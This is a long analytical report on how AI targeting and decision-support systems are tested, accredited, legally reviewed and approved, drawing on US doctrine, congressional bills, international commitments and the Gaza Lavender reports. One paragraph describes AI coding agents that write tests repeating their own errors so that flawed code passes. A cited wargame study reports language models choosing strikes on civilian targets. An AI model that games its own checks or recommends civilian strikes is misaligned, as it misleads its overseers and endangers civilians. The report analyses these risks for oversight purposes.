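In the last case, engineers retrain a model to stop it mistaking fuel trucks for missile launchers. Retraining changes the model's internal numbers throughout, even if the engineers change no code, so the new version might start to mistake school buses for launchers. Retesting only fuel trucks would miss the problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that even repeating the training on the same images can produce a different model. The manual governs operational tests, which are tests under realistic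 conditions, for systems that contain AI.

It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to adjust its settings. Engineers call the second set "validation data", although using it does not validate the model in the sense of instruction 5000.61. Developers and testers share a third set for checking the finished model. The fourth, independent set shares no examples with the others, and testers keep it from the developers. It should include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and grow over time. For a retrained launcher detector, the result on the fourth set is the most informative, because the developers cannot have adjusted the model to fit that set.

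AI coding agents, which write and edit code from instructions, present another problem. If an agent rewrites the program that looks up hazard distances, a person can still read the changes and redo the calculation, so ordinary verification works better here than it does after retraining. But an agent can edit many files at once, and it may also write the tests. If it misapplies the rule for rounding distances, the program and the tests may contain the same mistake, so the tests will pass anyway. Testers should therefore use cases that someone else prepared, and compare the full list of changes with what the engineer requested. Neither instruction 5000.61 nor the published parts of the weapon-effects programme's report set out special rules for such agents, but the record must name a person or organisation responsible for the checks, so a note that "the agent tested it" would not be enough.

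### Where learned models strain the process

Instruction 5000.61 comes from a tradition of physical models and simulations, but the Pentagon applies it more widely. The Department of Defense (2025) lists it among the relevant policies in a guidebook on testing autonomous systems. The instruction's main requirement, evidence for a particular use, suits machine learning well because a learned model is especially likely to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

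In an invented example, testers try a vehicle detector on 1,000 images, 950 of desert and 50 of snow. It correctly labels 912 of the desert images and 30 of the snow images, for an overall accuracy of 94.2 percent. A unit that used it in a northern winter would get 60 percent. The overall figure may seem to support accreditation if the statement of intended use reads "detect vehicles in drone video", but the weakness is obvious if the statement specifies the terrain, season, altitude and camera. Any average over groups of unequal size can hide a weakness in this way.

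Technical measures of a model, such as its accuracy on images, may also not correlate directly with its performance in operations, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation (CNAS, 2025). An analyst might dismiss a false detection of a launcher in the middle of a lake within seconds, but spend an hour on one beside a military road, or accept it as real. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its human users. It also wants testing to continue after the system enters service, because the conditions and the model may both change.

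Supplier updates make it harder to know which version of a model people are relying on. A company may replace a model it hosts without changing the screen its customers see, leaving the accreditation file describing a version that no longer runs. A military customer can ask to keep a fixed version and test the next one beside it, but its power to insist depends largely on the contract. Keeping the old version may also mean going without a fix for a security flaw or a known error.

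General-purpose language models fit the process worst because the same model can summarise a radio intercept, suggest a bomb and draft the legal case for using it. Accurate summaries are little evidence that it chooses bombs well. A workable approach would be to accredit the model for one narrow task, with fixed instructions, data and outputs, and treat a change to any of them as a new version. This approach is an inference from the rules, which do not describe it. Staff could still use the model outside the approved task, so the software would have to block such requests, or someone would have to check how staff use it.

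The choice of model can matter a good deal. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, play out a simulated air conflict. In each run, one model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power facilities, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model completed ten runs in each of three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

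| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models whose average number of civilian strikes differed significantly. The models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use strikes, which can be lawful. Drinkall also used three past attacks to give each type of civilian and dual-use strike a casualty value, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed some of the more harmful choices.

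Six nations could take up to 252 actions in a run. A player who used every action at random would strike civilian targets about 42 times, far more often than any of the three models did. But a directly civilian target should never be on a list of recommended strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, because half the options were strikes. The study had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three.

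The models in the experiment played governments rather than advising an officer on real intelligence, so the percentages do not predict how often a military system would nominate a hospital. The differences between models are more relevant to accreditation. According to Pentagon officials, Maven's operators replaced Claude with models from other companies. If so, tests of Claude's targeting advice would not show how its replacements behave, even if the task and the screen stayed the same.

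### The Pentagon's test rules and offices

The test rules also leave a gap for language models. Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples. The Department of Defense excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers an image model that labels launchers but not a language model that drafts the target file. The Pentagon's chief AI office issues its own guidance and other testing rules still apply to the language model, but a programme manager has no equally specific procedure for operational tests.

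Part of the difficulty is how the Pentagon divides its rules. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and software, explain that instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is of the second kind and supports developmental testing, which engineers carry out while they are still building a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the same office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" and says that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

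In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to cut its staff from 94 to 46. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* still appeared in March 2026, signed by Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the office had removed the menu of annual reports from its publications page and had limited access to its link for the current list of programmes under oversight to people with a military access card. The DOT&E website now lists its annual reports, including the latest one. But if the oversight list remains restricted, outsiders cannot easily tell which targeting systems the office is watching.

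Even a well-staffed test office depends on what a programme planned years earlier. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined that planning stage in the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, the standard route for buying custom software. They compared a conventional flight planner with a hypothetical "Targeting AI" that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For each system, they judged whether written policies gave the project team enough direction on five planning problems. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it set a direct requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but insufficient, and "absent" if there was none.

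| Problem | Rating for the Targeting AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Testing | Explicit | Specific AI guidance exists, but mostly outside the core rules |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and maintenance | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
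| Human oversight | Partial | Broad principles, but no required plan or review before development starts |

The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner, whose operators can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. Operators of the Targeting AI must recognise when its recommendations have become unreliable and be able to override them. Under the core rules, a project could move into development without anyone confirming that the design allows operators to do both. Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI branch of the pathway, with mandatory plans for training data, retraining, rollback and human oversight.

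One analyst assigned all the ratings, and both systems were fictional. The study therefore shows gaps in the written guidance but cannot show how real projects perform, since a capable project team might fill those gaps itself. The study also did not cover instruction 5000.61 or manual 5000.101. Adding them might strengthen the case on human oversight, since the manual includes instructions for testers to examine how people and software work together. It would probably not change the rating for updates, because instruction 5000.61 has no explicit trigger for renewed accreditation either.

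The study may overstate the support for the rules on updates. Its case rests partly on a White House memorandum that encourages agencies to write monitoring, testing and rollback into AI contracts. That memorandum exempts national security systems, which include those for the command and control of military forces, so a real targeting programme would probably have less support than the fictional one.

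### The Article 36 weapons review

Accreditation concerns whether a model is good enough for a task, which is separate from the legal review of whether a military may lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons. States carry out these reviews themselves, rarely publish them and need no approval from an international body.

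Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. Supporters of the narrow reading argue that a target-ranking program is not a weapon because it cannot injure anyone. A person still decides on each strike, they say, and must apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions at that point. They add that radios, maps and spreadsheets also influence attacks, and that a duty to review all of them would leave lawyers less time for weapons that may be inherently unlawful.

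Supporters of the broader reading point to the words "means or method of warfare", which would add little if Article 36 covered only munitions. A program that recommends people as targets can change whom a force kills more than a new type of bomb does. If it misidentifies clinics as headquarters in one city, lawyers who review strikes one at a time may never see the pattern, but a review before deployment might reveal it. The treaty does not define the phrase, so its text alone does not settle the dispute.

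Basing the review requirement on what software does would avoid the worst results of both readings. A general-purpose map would need no review, but software that nominates targets, recommends weapons or estimates civilian harm would. This would be a policy choice, and states do not agree that the treaty requires it. The reviewing lawyers would also need good test data. They could not judge a launcher detector by its overall accuracy without knowing how often it labels buses as launchers.

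Updates raise the same problem for weapons reviews as for accreditation. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons if a state modifies them in a way that alters their function. A model that engineers retrain every month might therefore need many reviews, or a standing rule about which changes require one. A new label for civilian vehicles could matter legally, while a faster way of loading images probably would not.

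The United Kingdom, a party to the protocol, has a process that depends less on the definition of a weapon. In November 2024, its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a target-ranking program even if lawyers conclude that Article 36 does not. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. US accreditation is narrower. It can establish that a given version is accurate enough for its task, but this does not settle whether the armed forces should use AI for that task at all. In both countries, the final decision stays inside the defence ministry that wants to use the system.

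## Who must approve a strike, and what does each approval vouch for?

Accreditation and weapons reviews take place before a force relies on a system. Each strike then needs its own approvals, and the people who give them vouch for different things. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of slides, outlines the US sequence for a planned strike. The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine several times since, most recently in April 2026. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the 2018 edition is the newest the public can read. The sequence has probably changed less than the details, since recent accounts of US doctrine still describe the same six phases.

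### A planned strike, step by step

Suppose a model that scans satellite images marks a building on an industrial estate as a drone workshop, and an analyst nominates it for attack. The Joint Staff sums up a nomination as "Here's a possible target", and a nomination means no more than that, whether a person or a program makes it.

Intelligence agencies then vet the target. Their analysts examine what the building is, exactly where it stands, what people do there and which civilian objects are nearby. They also consider what intelligence the US would lose by destroying it, since a workshop whose telephones the US is tapping may be more useful intact. These analysts are the people most likely to see the original images, intercepts and reports. The agencies vote on each target, and an agency that votes in favour vouches that the building is a drone workshop. The Joint Staff describes the result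 as advice, which suggests that a vote against would not stop the strike by itself.

Staff at the military command then validate the target. Validation here means checking that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may attack). The staff vouch that a drone workshop is worth attacking and that the rules allow it. They work largely from the description that the agencies have vetted, so they don't independently vouch that this building is a drone workshop. They can return the nomination for more work or keep it off the target list.

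The collateral damage analyst sees images of the site, database entries for the surrounding buildings and the proposed weapon. Passing an approved course makes an analyst "qualified". The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require the analyst to be certified by their command, or one of its service components, and to know the rules of engagement for the region. By submitting an estimate, the analyst vouches that they applied the method correctly to the information supplied. The analyst must halt the process if nobody has identified the target, but otherwise has no power to refuse the strike.

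A military lawyer, known in the US forces as a judge advocate, then advises the commander. The lawyer reads the target file, the estimate and the rules of engagement, and vouches that the strike would be lawful if the facts in the file are right. The commander can reject this advice, but an objection can be decisive, as when a lawyer in Florida stopped the strike on Mullah Omar in 2001. Overriding the lawyer also creates a record that investigators may read later.

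The engagement authority, the commander empowered to order the strike, reviews all the earlier steps and any recent changes to the target list, and must confirm that the decision falls within his or her own authority. By approving the strike, the commander vouches that the attack is proportionate, a judgement no one else in the chain can make on the commander's behalf. This approval is the clearest example of a sign-off because a named person with the power to refuse gives it. But the commander usually sees a briefing rather than the evidence behind it.

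Under the rules the Joint Staff described in 2009, the President or the Secretary of Defense had to approve strikes on "sensitive" targets. These were normally targets whose final damage estimate was "high", or that either official had singled out because an attack carried an unacceptable strategic risk. Such an official can refuse on political grounds that a commander in the field might not consider. But the official is further than anyone else in the chain from the evidence about whether the building is a workshop. Sending a decision upward adds authority and caution, but it adds knowledge only if someone checks the sources again.

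The aircrew or drone operators come last. They may see something on their sensors that is not in the file, and the law requires them to hold fire if the target turns out to be civilian. They vouch that they are attacking the approved building and that nothing they can see makes the attack unlawful.

Because each person checks something different, an error may have only one real chance of discovery. The following errors are invented:

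| Error | Who is best placed to notice | Why the other approvals may not help |
|---|---|---|
| The building makes water pumps, not drones | Intelligence analysts | Later reviewers start from the description in the file |
| The workshop closed last month | Intelligence analysts and validation staff | The location, the estimate and the legal advice all look correct |
| Displaced families live in the warehouse next door | The damage analyst, or anyone watching the site | The lawyer and the commander see only the estimate |
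| The estimate is right, but too high for such a minor target | The lawyer and the commander | The analysts do not weigh military advantage |
| A school bus has stopped outside | The aircrew | Everyone else finished work hours earlier |

A file with six approvals may therefore contain only one serious check that the building is a drone workshop. In 2009 the US Joint Staff called positive identification an "inherent responsibility" of all commanders, observers, intelligence analysts, weapon operators and targeting personnel. It defined the standard as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate target, without giving a percentage. In 2015, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the damage method to reflect that identification was not primarily the damage analyst's job. Specialists do better work when they have one clear task, but if everyone is responsible for identification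 and most people's main task is something else, each of them can reasonably assume that a colleague has checked it properly.

### Strikes at short notice

A dynamic strike compresses these steps. The Joint Staff divides such a strike into finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing how to attack it, engaging it and assessing the result. Suppose a drone crew sees a truck with a missile launcher leave a shed and head for a town. The crew may have ten minutes to act, which is too little time for the intelligence agencies to vote or for anyone to prepare a full file.

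The aircrew, or a forward air controller directing aircraft from the ground, may instead make the quick "field" estimate. One person may then vouch for the identification, the position and the absence of civilians, which separate offices vouch for in a planned strike. The commander hears a description over the radio and perhaps watches the same video. A lawyer may be in the operations centre, but has to advise on the same few facts. The commander can still refuse, but has little to base the decision on except trust in the caller and the general risk of waiting.

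According to the Joint Staff's chart for Afghanistan, a unit asked for a strike, and targeting cells at several headquarters worked together on the damage estimate. They consulted the intelligence agencies "when necessary". The staff then briefed a commander, who approved or rejected the strike. US rules of engagement applied to American aircraft and other rules to allied ones, so the same target could require different permissions depending on which aircraft was available.

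Dynamic strikes have the advantage over planned ones that the crew is watching the target live, whereas a planner may rely on an image that is 90 days old. Live video is better evidence of whether people are standing beside a truck than of who is inside a shed or what the truck did yesterday. Some dynamic targets have already been fully vetted, and the force is only waiting for them to appear. The risk is greatest when the target is new and most of the facts come from one person's reading of a few minutes of video.

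### When a second reviewer helps

The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and each reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones.

The first reviewer catches 60 of the wrong nominations and passes 40. If the second reviewer works independently, he or she catches 60 percent of those 40, which is 24, and only 16 get through. In general, with *n* independent reviewers who each catch a share *c* of the errors:

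wrong nominations that pass = wrong nominations × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

A third independent reviewer would reduce the number to about 6. But if the second reviewer accepts whatever the first one passed, all 40 get through, even though every file has two signatures.

Reviewers can also fall between these extremes. If the second reviewer follows the first in half the cases and examines the rest properly, 20 of the 40 pass unexamined and the reviewer misses 8 of the other 20, so 28 get through.

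Two reviewers can also miss the same errors without ever speaking to each other. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong nominations look suspicious on the screen, and each reviewer catches 90 percent of them. The other 50 look correct because the underlying data are wrong, and each reviewer catches only 30 percent of those. Each reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors overall. On average, both reviewers miss 0.5 of the suspicious-looking errors (50 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 24.5 of the others (50 × 0.7 × 0.7).

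| Arrangement | Wrong nominations that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 |
| Two independent reviewers | 16 |
| Two reviewers who work separately but share a blind spot | 25 |
| Two reviewers, the second following the first half the time | 28 |
| Two reviewers, the second always following the first | 40 |

Extra reviewers cannot catch a flaw that is invisible in the data they all use. If 60 of 100 errors were obvious and the other 40 were undetectable, ten reviewers would miss the same 40 as one reviewer.

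Independent review also rejects some genuine targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 900 correct nominations, one reviewer loses 90 genuine targets and two lose 171. A commander under pressure may regard the second reviewer mainly as a source of delay and lost targets, because the mistakes that the reviewer prevents are never seen. A force that wants to prevent those mistakes has to accept some delay and lost targets, and could reserve the second review for strikes that put the most civilians at risk.

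### One database, one screen

US procedures deliberately rely on shared information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff required every no-strike list to be kept in a single database, the Modernized Integrated Database, which they called the authoritative national source on protected places. One office of the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the entries for schools, religious sites and water facilities, and the agency's medical intelligence centre maintained those for clinics and hospitals. The regional combatant commander approved the no-strike list, and the commander's staff was supposed to name one coordinator to manage it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has since been building a successor to the database.

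This arrangement makes sense because if each headquarters kept its own list, a hospital might be protected on one and missing from another. A shared database also lets a correction reach everyone, and the Joint Staff said in 2009 that commands updated and distributed the lists daily. But if the database lists a new clinic as a warehouse, the intelligence analyst, the damage analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all read the same entry. They will then seem to have confirmed it independently, although they all relied on what one person entered.

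A shared screen can have the same effect on a whole chain of reviewers. Lyngaas's CNN report from May 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that people used to move detections by hand between "eight or nine systems" and that Maven brings the work into one. This saves time and avoids copying errors. Many of the people who moved detections by hand may have passed them on without checking them. But if the first screen now shows a coloured box labelled "drone workshop", everyone who opens the file afterwards starts with the same label, and a reviewer who sees that three colleagues have already approved it has one more reason to agree.

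A force could keep the shared system and restore some independence by asking one analyst to identify the building from the original images before seeing the model's label or anyone else's decision. A different sensor would help more than a second look at the same picture, since radar may show heavy machinery that a camera cannot. The force could also assign a reviewer to look for evidence that the building is civilian. Each method takes time and skilled people. In the invented example, replacing two followers with two independent reviewers prevents 24 wrong attacks, which simply adding more signatures would not do.

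### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the human

The best-known US rule on human judgement is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts, and the Pentagon replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

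The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a requirement about design, and it does not oblige a person to approve each attack. The department does not define "appropriate". US officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible, because a missile-defence gun with seconds to react needs a different kind of supervision from a drone that searches for vehicles for hours. A flexible standard suits such different weapons, but it makes a breach hard for an outsider to prove.

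Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must give approval again before forces receive the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, and neither do certain supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback and let them switch functions on and off. A new version needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets or operating conditions differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it.

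A Pentagon official told CNN the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive's text, which permits autonomous weapons after senior review.

Most decision-support systems probably fall outside the directive. It covers weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A platform such as Maven, which displays possible targets to people who then order a strike by other means, appears to fit the exclusion. If so, the directive applies to an image-recognition model in a missile's guidance system but not to the same model used as an intelligence tool, even if an analyst's recommendation based on it leads to a much larger attack.

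Whether targeting software is part of a weapon system is open to argument. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons plus all the related equipment, services and personnel they need to function. If the software sends coordinates straight to a launcher and the operator only presses "approve", it may well count as related equipment. Software that writes a briefing for a commander is much less likely to count.

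*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, argues for closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover the most consequential software, but it could also cover much routine intelligence work. Three senior officials could not sensibly review every update to all that software, so the definition would need a limit, such as including only software that nominates targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* more modestly calls for tighter definitions, because officials and commentators often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

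NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* identifies a different gap, claiming that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. This is too broad for AI inside weapons, because the Department of Defense requires such AI to follow its five ethical principles and makes its AI office responsible for guidance on how to test it. Under one of these principles, from 2020, personnel should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI in general. The principle therefore applies to decision-support systems, but they lack the senior review that enforces it for autonomous weapons.

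The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new edition appears to have become public by early October, so the 2023 edition is still the latest that outsiders can examine. Senator Ruben Gallego warned against a rapid rewrite in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

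The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests where some officials want to go. It applies to targeting as a whole, so it is more relevant to decision support than the directive is. Bloomberg News reporters reviewed the doctrine and found a new chapter on the future, which describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". After such a move, an action could go ahead unless a person intervened in time, rather than waiting for a person to start it. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise such systems now, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

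### Congress and the missing legal limit

Lyngaas reports that US law makes commanders responsible for their decisions to use lethal force and for the consequences, but has no explicit rule about which parts of targeting a force may hand to AI. The Pentagon likewise told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

A commander who attacks a clinic without taking feasible steps to verify the target breaks the legal rule on precautions, whatever software was involved. But no provision sets a minimum time for review, requires a second source or gives an approving officer the right to see the original image. In January 2026 Hegseth required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The law contains few rules specific to AI, so that phrase allows nearly everything that the general rules on attack allow.

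Congress has considered filling part of the gap. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic they used to select targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

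The committee clearly wrote some of these duties with autonomous weapons in mind. Manual control, for example, matters on a drone but means little for a program that produces a list. The records would be valuable for decision-support systems if the final wording covers them. An investigator could then find out whether the workshop became a target because of a model's label, an old database entry or an analyst's mistake, which a signature at the bottom of the file cannot show. The repository could show whether the same error recurs in different units.

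Liang notes that the bill largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and calls for the department to "maximize" its use of AI. The Republican majority on the committee accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

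The committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. Under the committee's text, a person would decide whether to launch, but AI could still help choose the target. Supporters of Gillibrand's approach can argue that whoever shapes the list of options also shapes the decision. Opponents can argue that planners have long used computers to match warheads to targets, and that a broad ban might rule out useful calculations along with dangerous ones.

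The House committee's shorter version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it settle the details. Neither version was law by the start of October 2026. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, written after 1 October, still treats the content of the final bill as undecided.

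### International commitments on human judgement

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the international text that deals most directly with decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Its definition of military AI expressly includes decision-support systems as well as weapons, and its scope is broader than that of Directive 3000.09. States that endorse it pledge to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also pledge senior oversight of high-consequence uses and testing for clearly defined purposes. Because the declaration is not binding, a state that ignores it faces no legal penalty, and no outside body checks how long an officer spends on a target file.

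Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises this kind of commitment for its abstract language of "responsibility". The organisation worries that such wording can obscure states' existing duties under international law and hide where they need new ones. It wrote the paper for informal exchanges on military AI between governments and other organisations in Geneva in June 2026. The UN General Assembly had called for these exchanges in resolution 80/58, but because they were informal, they could not create binding rules.

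Human Rights Watch asked governments for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states had put safeguards in place, including reliable and lawfully collected data, explainable systems and "meaningful human control". For the organisation, such control includes keeping the speed and scale of the work within what users can mentally handle. An officer who has the formal power to refuse but must judge hundreds of files in a shift would not meet this standard, but might satisfy a rule that required only a human decision.

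The proposed moratorium would remove the main danger at once. It would clearly cover a program that nominates people for attack, since that program provides a basis for targeting decisions. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that detects a vehicle in a video, or one that warns a planner about an unlisted school. Banning the school detector could put civilians at greater risk. The armed forces that rely most on these systems are also the least likely to accept a pause, particularly during a war. Even without the moratorium, a state could adopt the demand for meaningful control by limiting how many files one officer may approve in an hour.

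The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and restrict the rest. Its work on decision support has instead concentrated on how people use the software, which it argues should help them make legal judgements without replacing those judgements.

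Governments have also focused mainly on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want to regulate or ban them. The United States has long opposed a ban and preferred voluntary commitments. A group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been working on elements of a possible agreement for a conference of the parties in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an outcome. Its mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes in its draft text as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks.

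A system falls outside that description if a person approves each target, even if the approval takes a few seconds and adds nothing. A treaty based on that description could therefore give a state a reason to keep a nominal approver. Human Rights Watch addresses this by asking states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". Compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector could find the "approve" button in the software without learning whether the officer who presses it ever refuses.

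## What happens to approval when machines produce targets faster?

Software can shorten almost every step before an approval, but an officer still has to read the files one at a time. If nominations arrive ten times as fast and the number of approvers stays the same, each file gets a tenth of the attention. A force can avoid this by training more approvers, preparing files earlier or letting some files wait. Public evidence of the choices armed forces have made comes mostly from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. It consists of official statements, interviews with named people and anonymous testimony, and the accounts often conflict.

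### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's armed forces (the IDF) have used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in Gaza to suggest buildings and other objects as possible targets, and Lavender, which deals with people. According to the IDF (2024), Gospel combines separate databases and points analysts to objects that may have a military connection. The IDF first used Gospel in operations in 2021. It describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that links information about members of armed groups, and denies that Lavender is a list of people the army may attack.

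Intelligence officers gave journalists a different account. The Conversation, summarising the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, reports that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that a former officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, published in the same magazine, that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to Common Dreams, a US news site.

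According to claims quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". They reportedly normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's selections were errors. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

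At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list who should not have been. These calculations only give a sense of scale, because the testimony does not establish that the army attacked everyone on the list or that every name received the same check. There is also no comparable figure for human analysts, so the 10 percent figure cannot show whether Lavender made more mistakes than they would have.

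The content of the officers' check may matter more than its length. Confirming that a target is male would reveal that the program had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a man who bought a militant's old telephone, even if the officer spent two minutes on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, also found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

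The army says its rules forbid this kind of review. Under its procedures, an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm separately for each attack. Army spokesman Nadav Shoshani also said that every target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander, according to GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*.

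The dispute is partly about what Lavender does. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the army denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which contradicts the reports of a risk score. UPI (2024) questioned Shoshani's distinction between a database of militants and a list of targets, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. It also cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call these tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process.

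The accounts of review are easier to reconcile. Both could be accurate, because the army describes what its analysts must do and the officers describe what some of them did in the first weeks of a war. A written procedure is weak evidence against testimony that people ignored it. But the testimony comes from a few people whom outsiders cannot question, and their experience may not have been typical. Figures for review times, refusals and errors would settle the matter, but the army's published account contains none.

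Even an analyst who follows the procedure may repeat a mistake. The army expects analysts to consult additional sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If an analyst checks a suggestion against the same faulty data, the suggestion will look correct.

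### A thousand targets in a day

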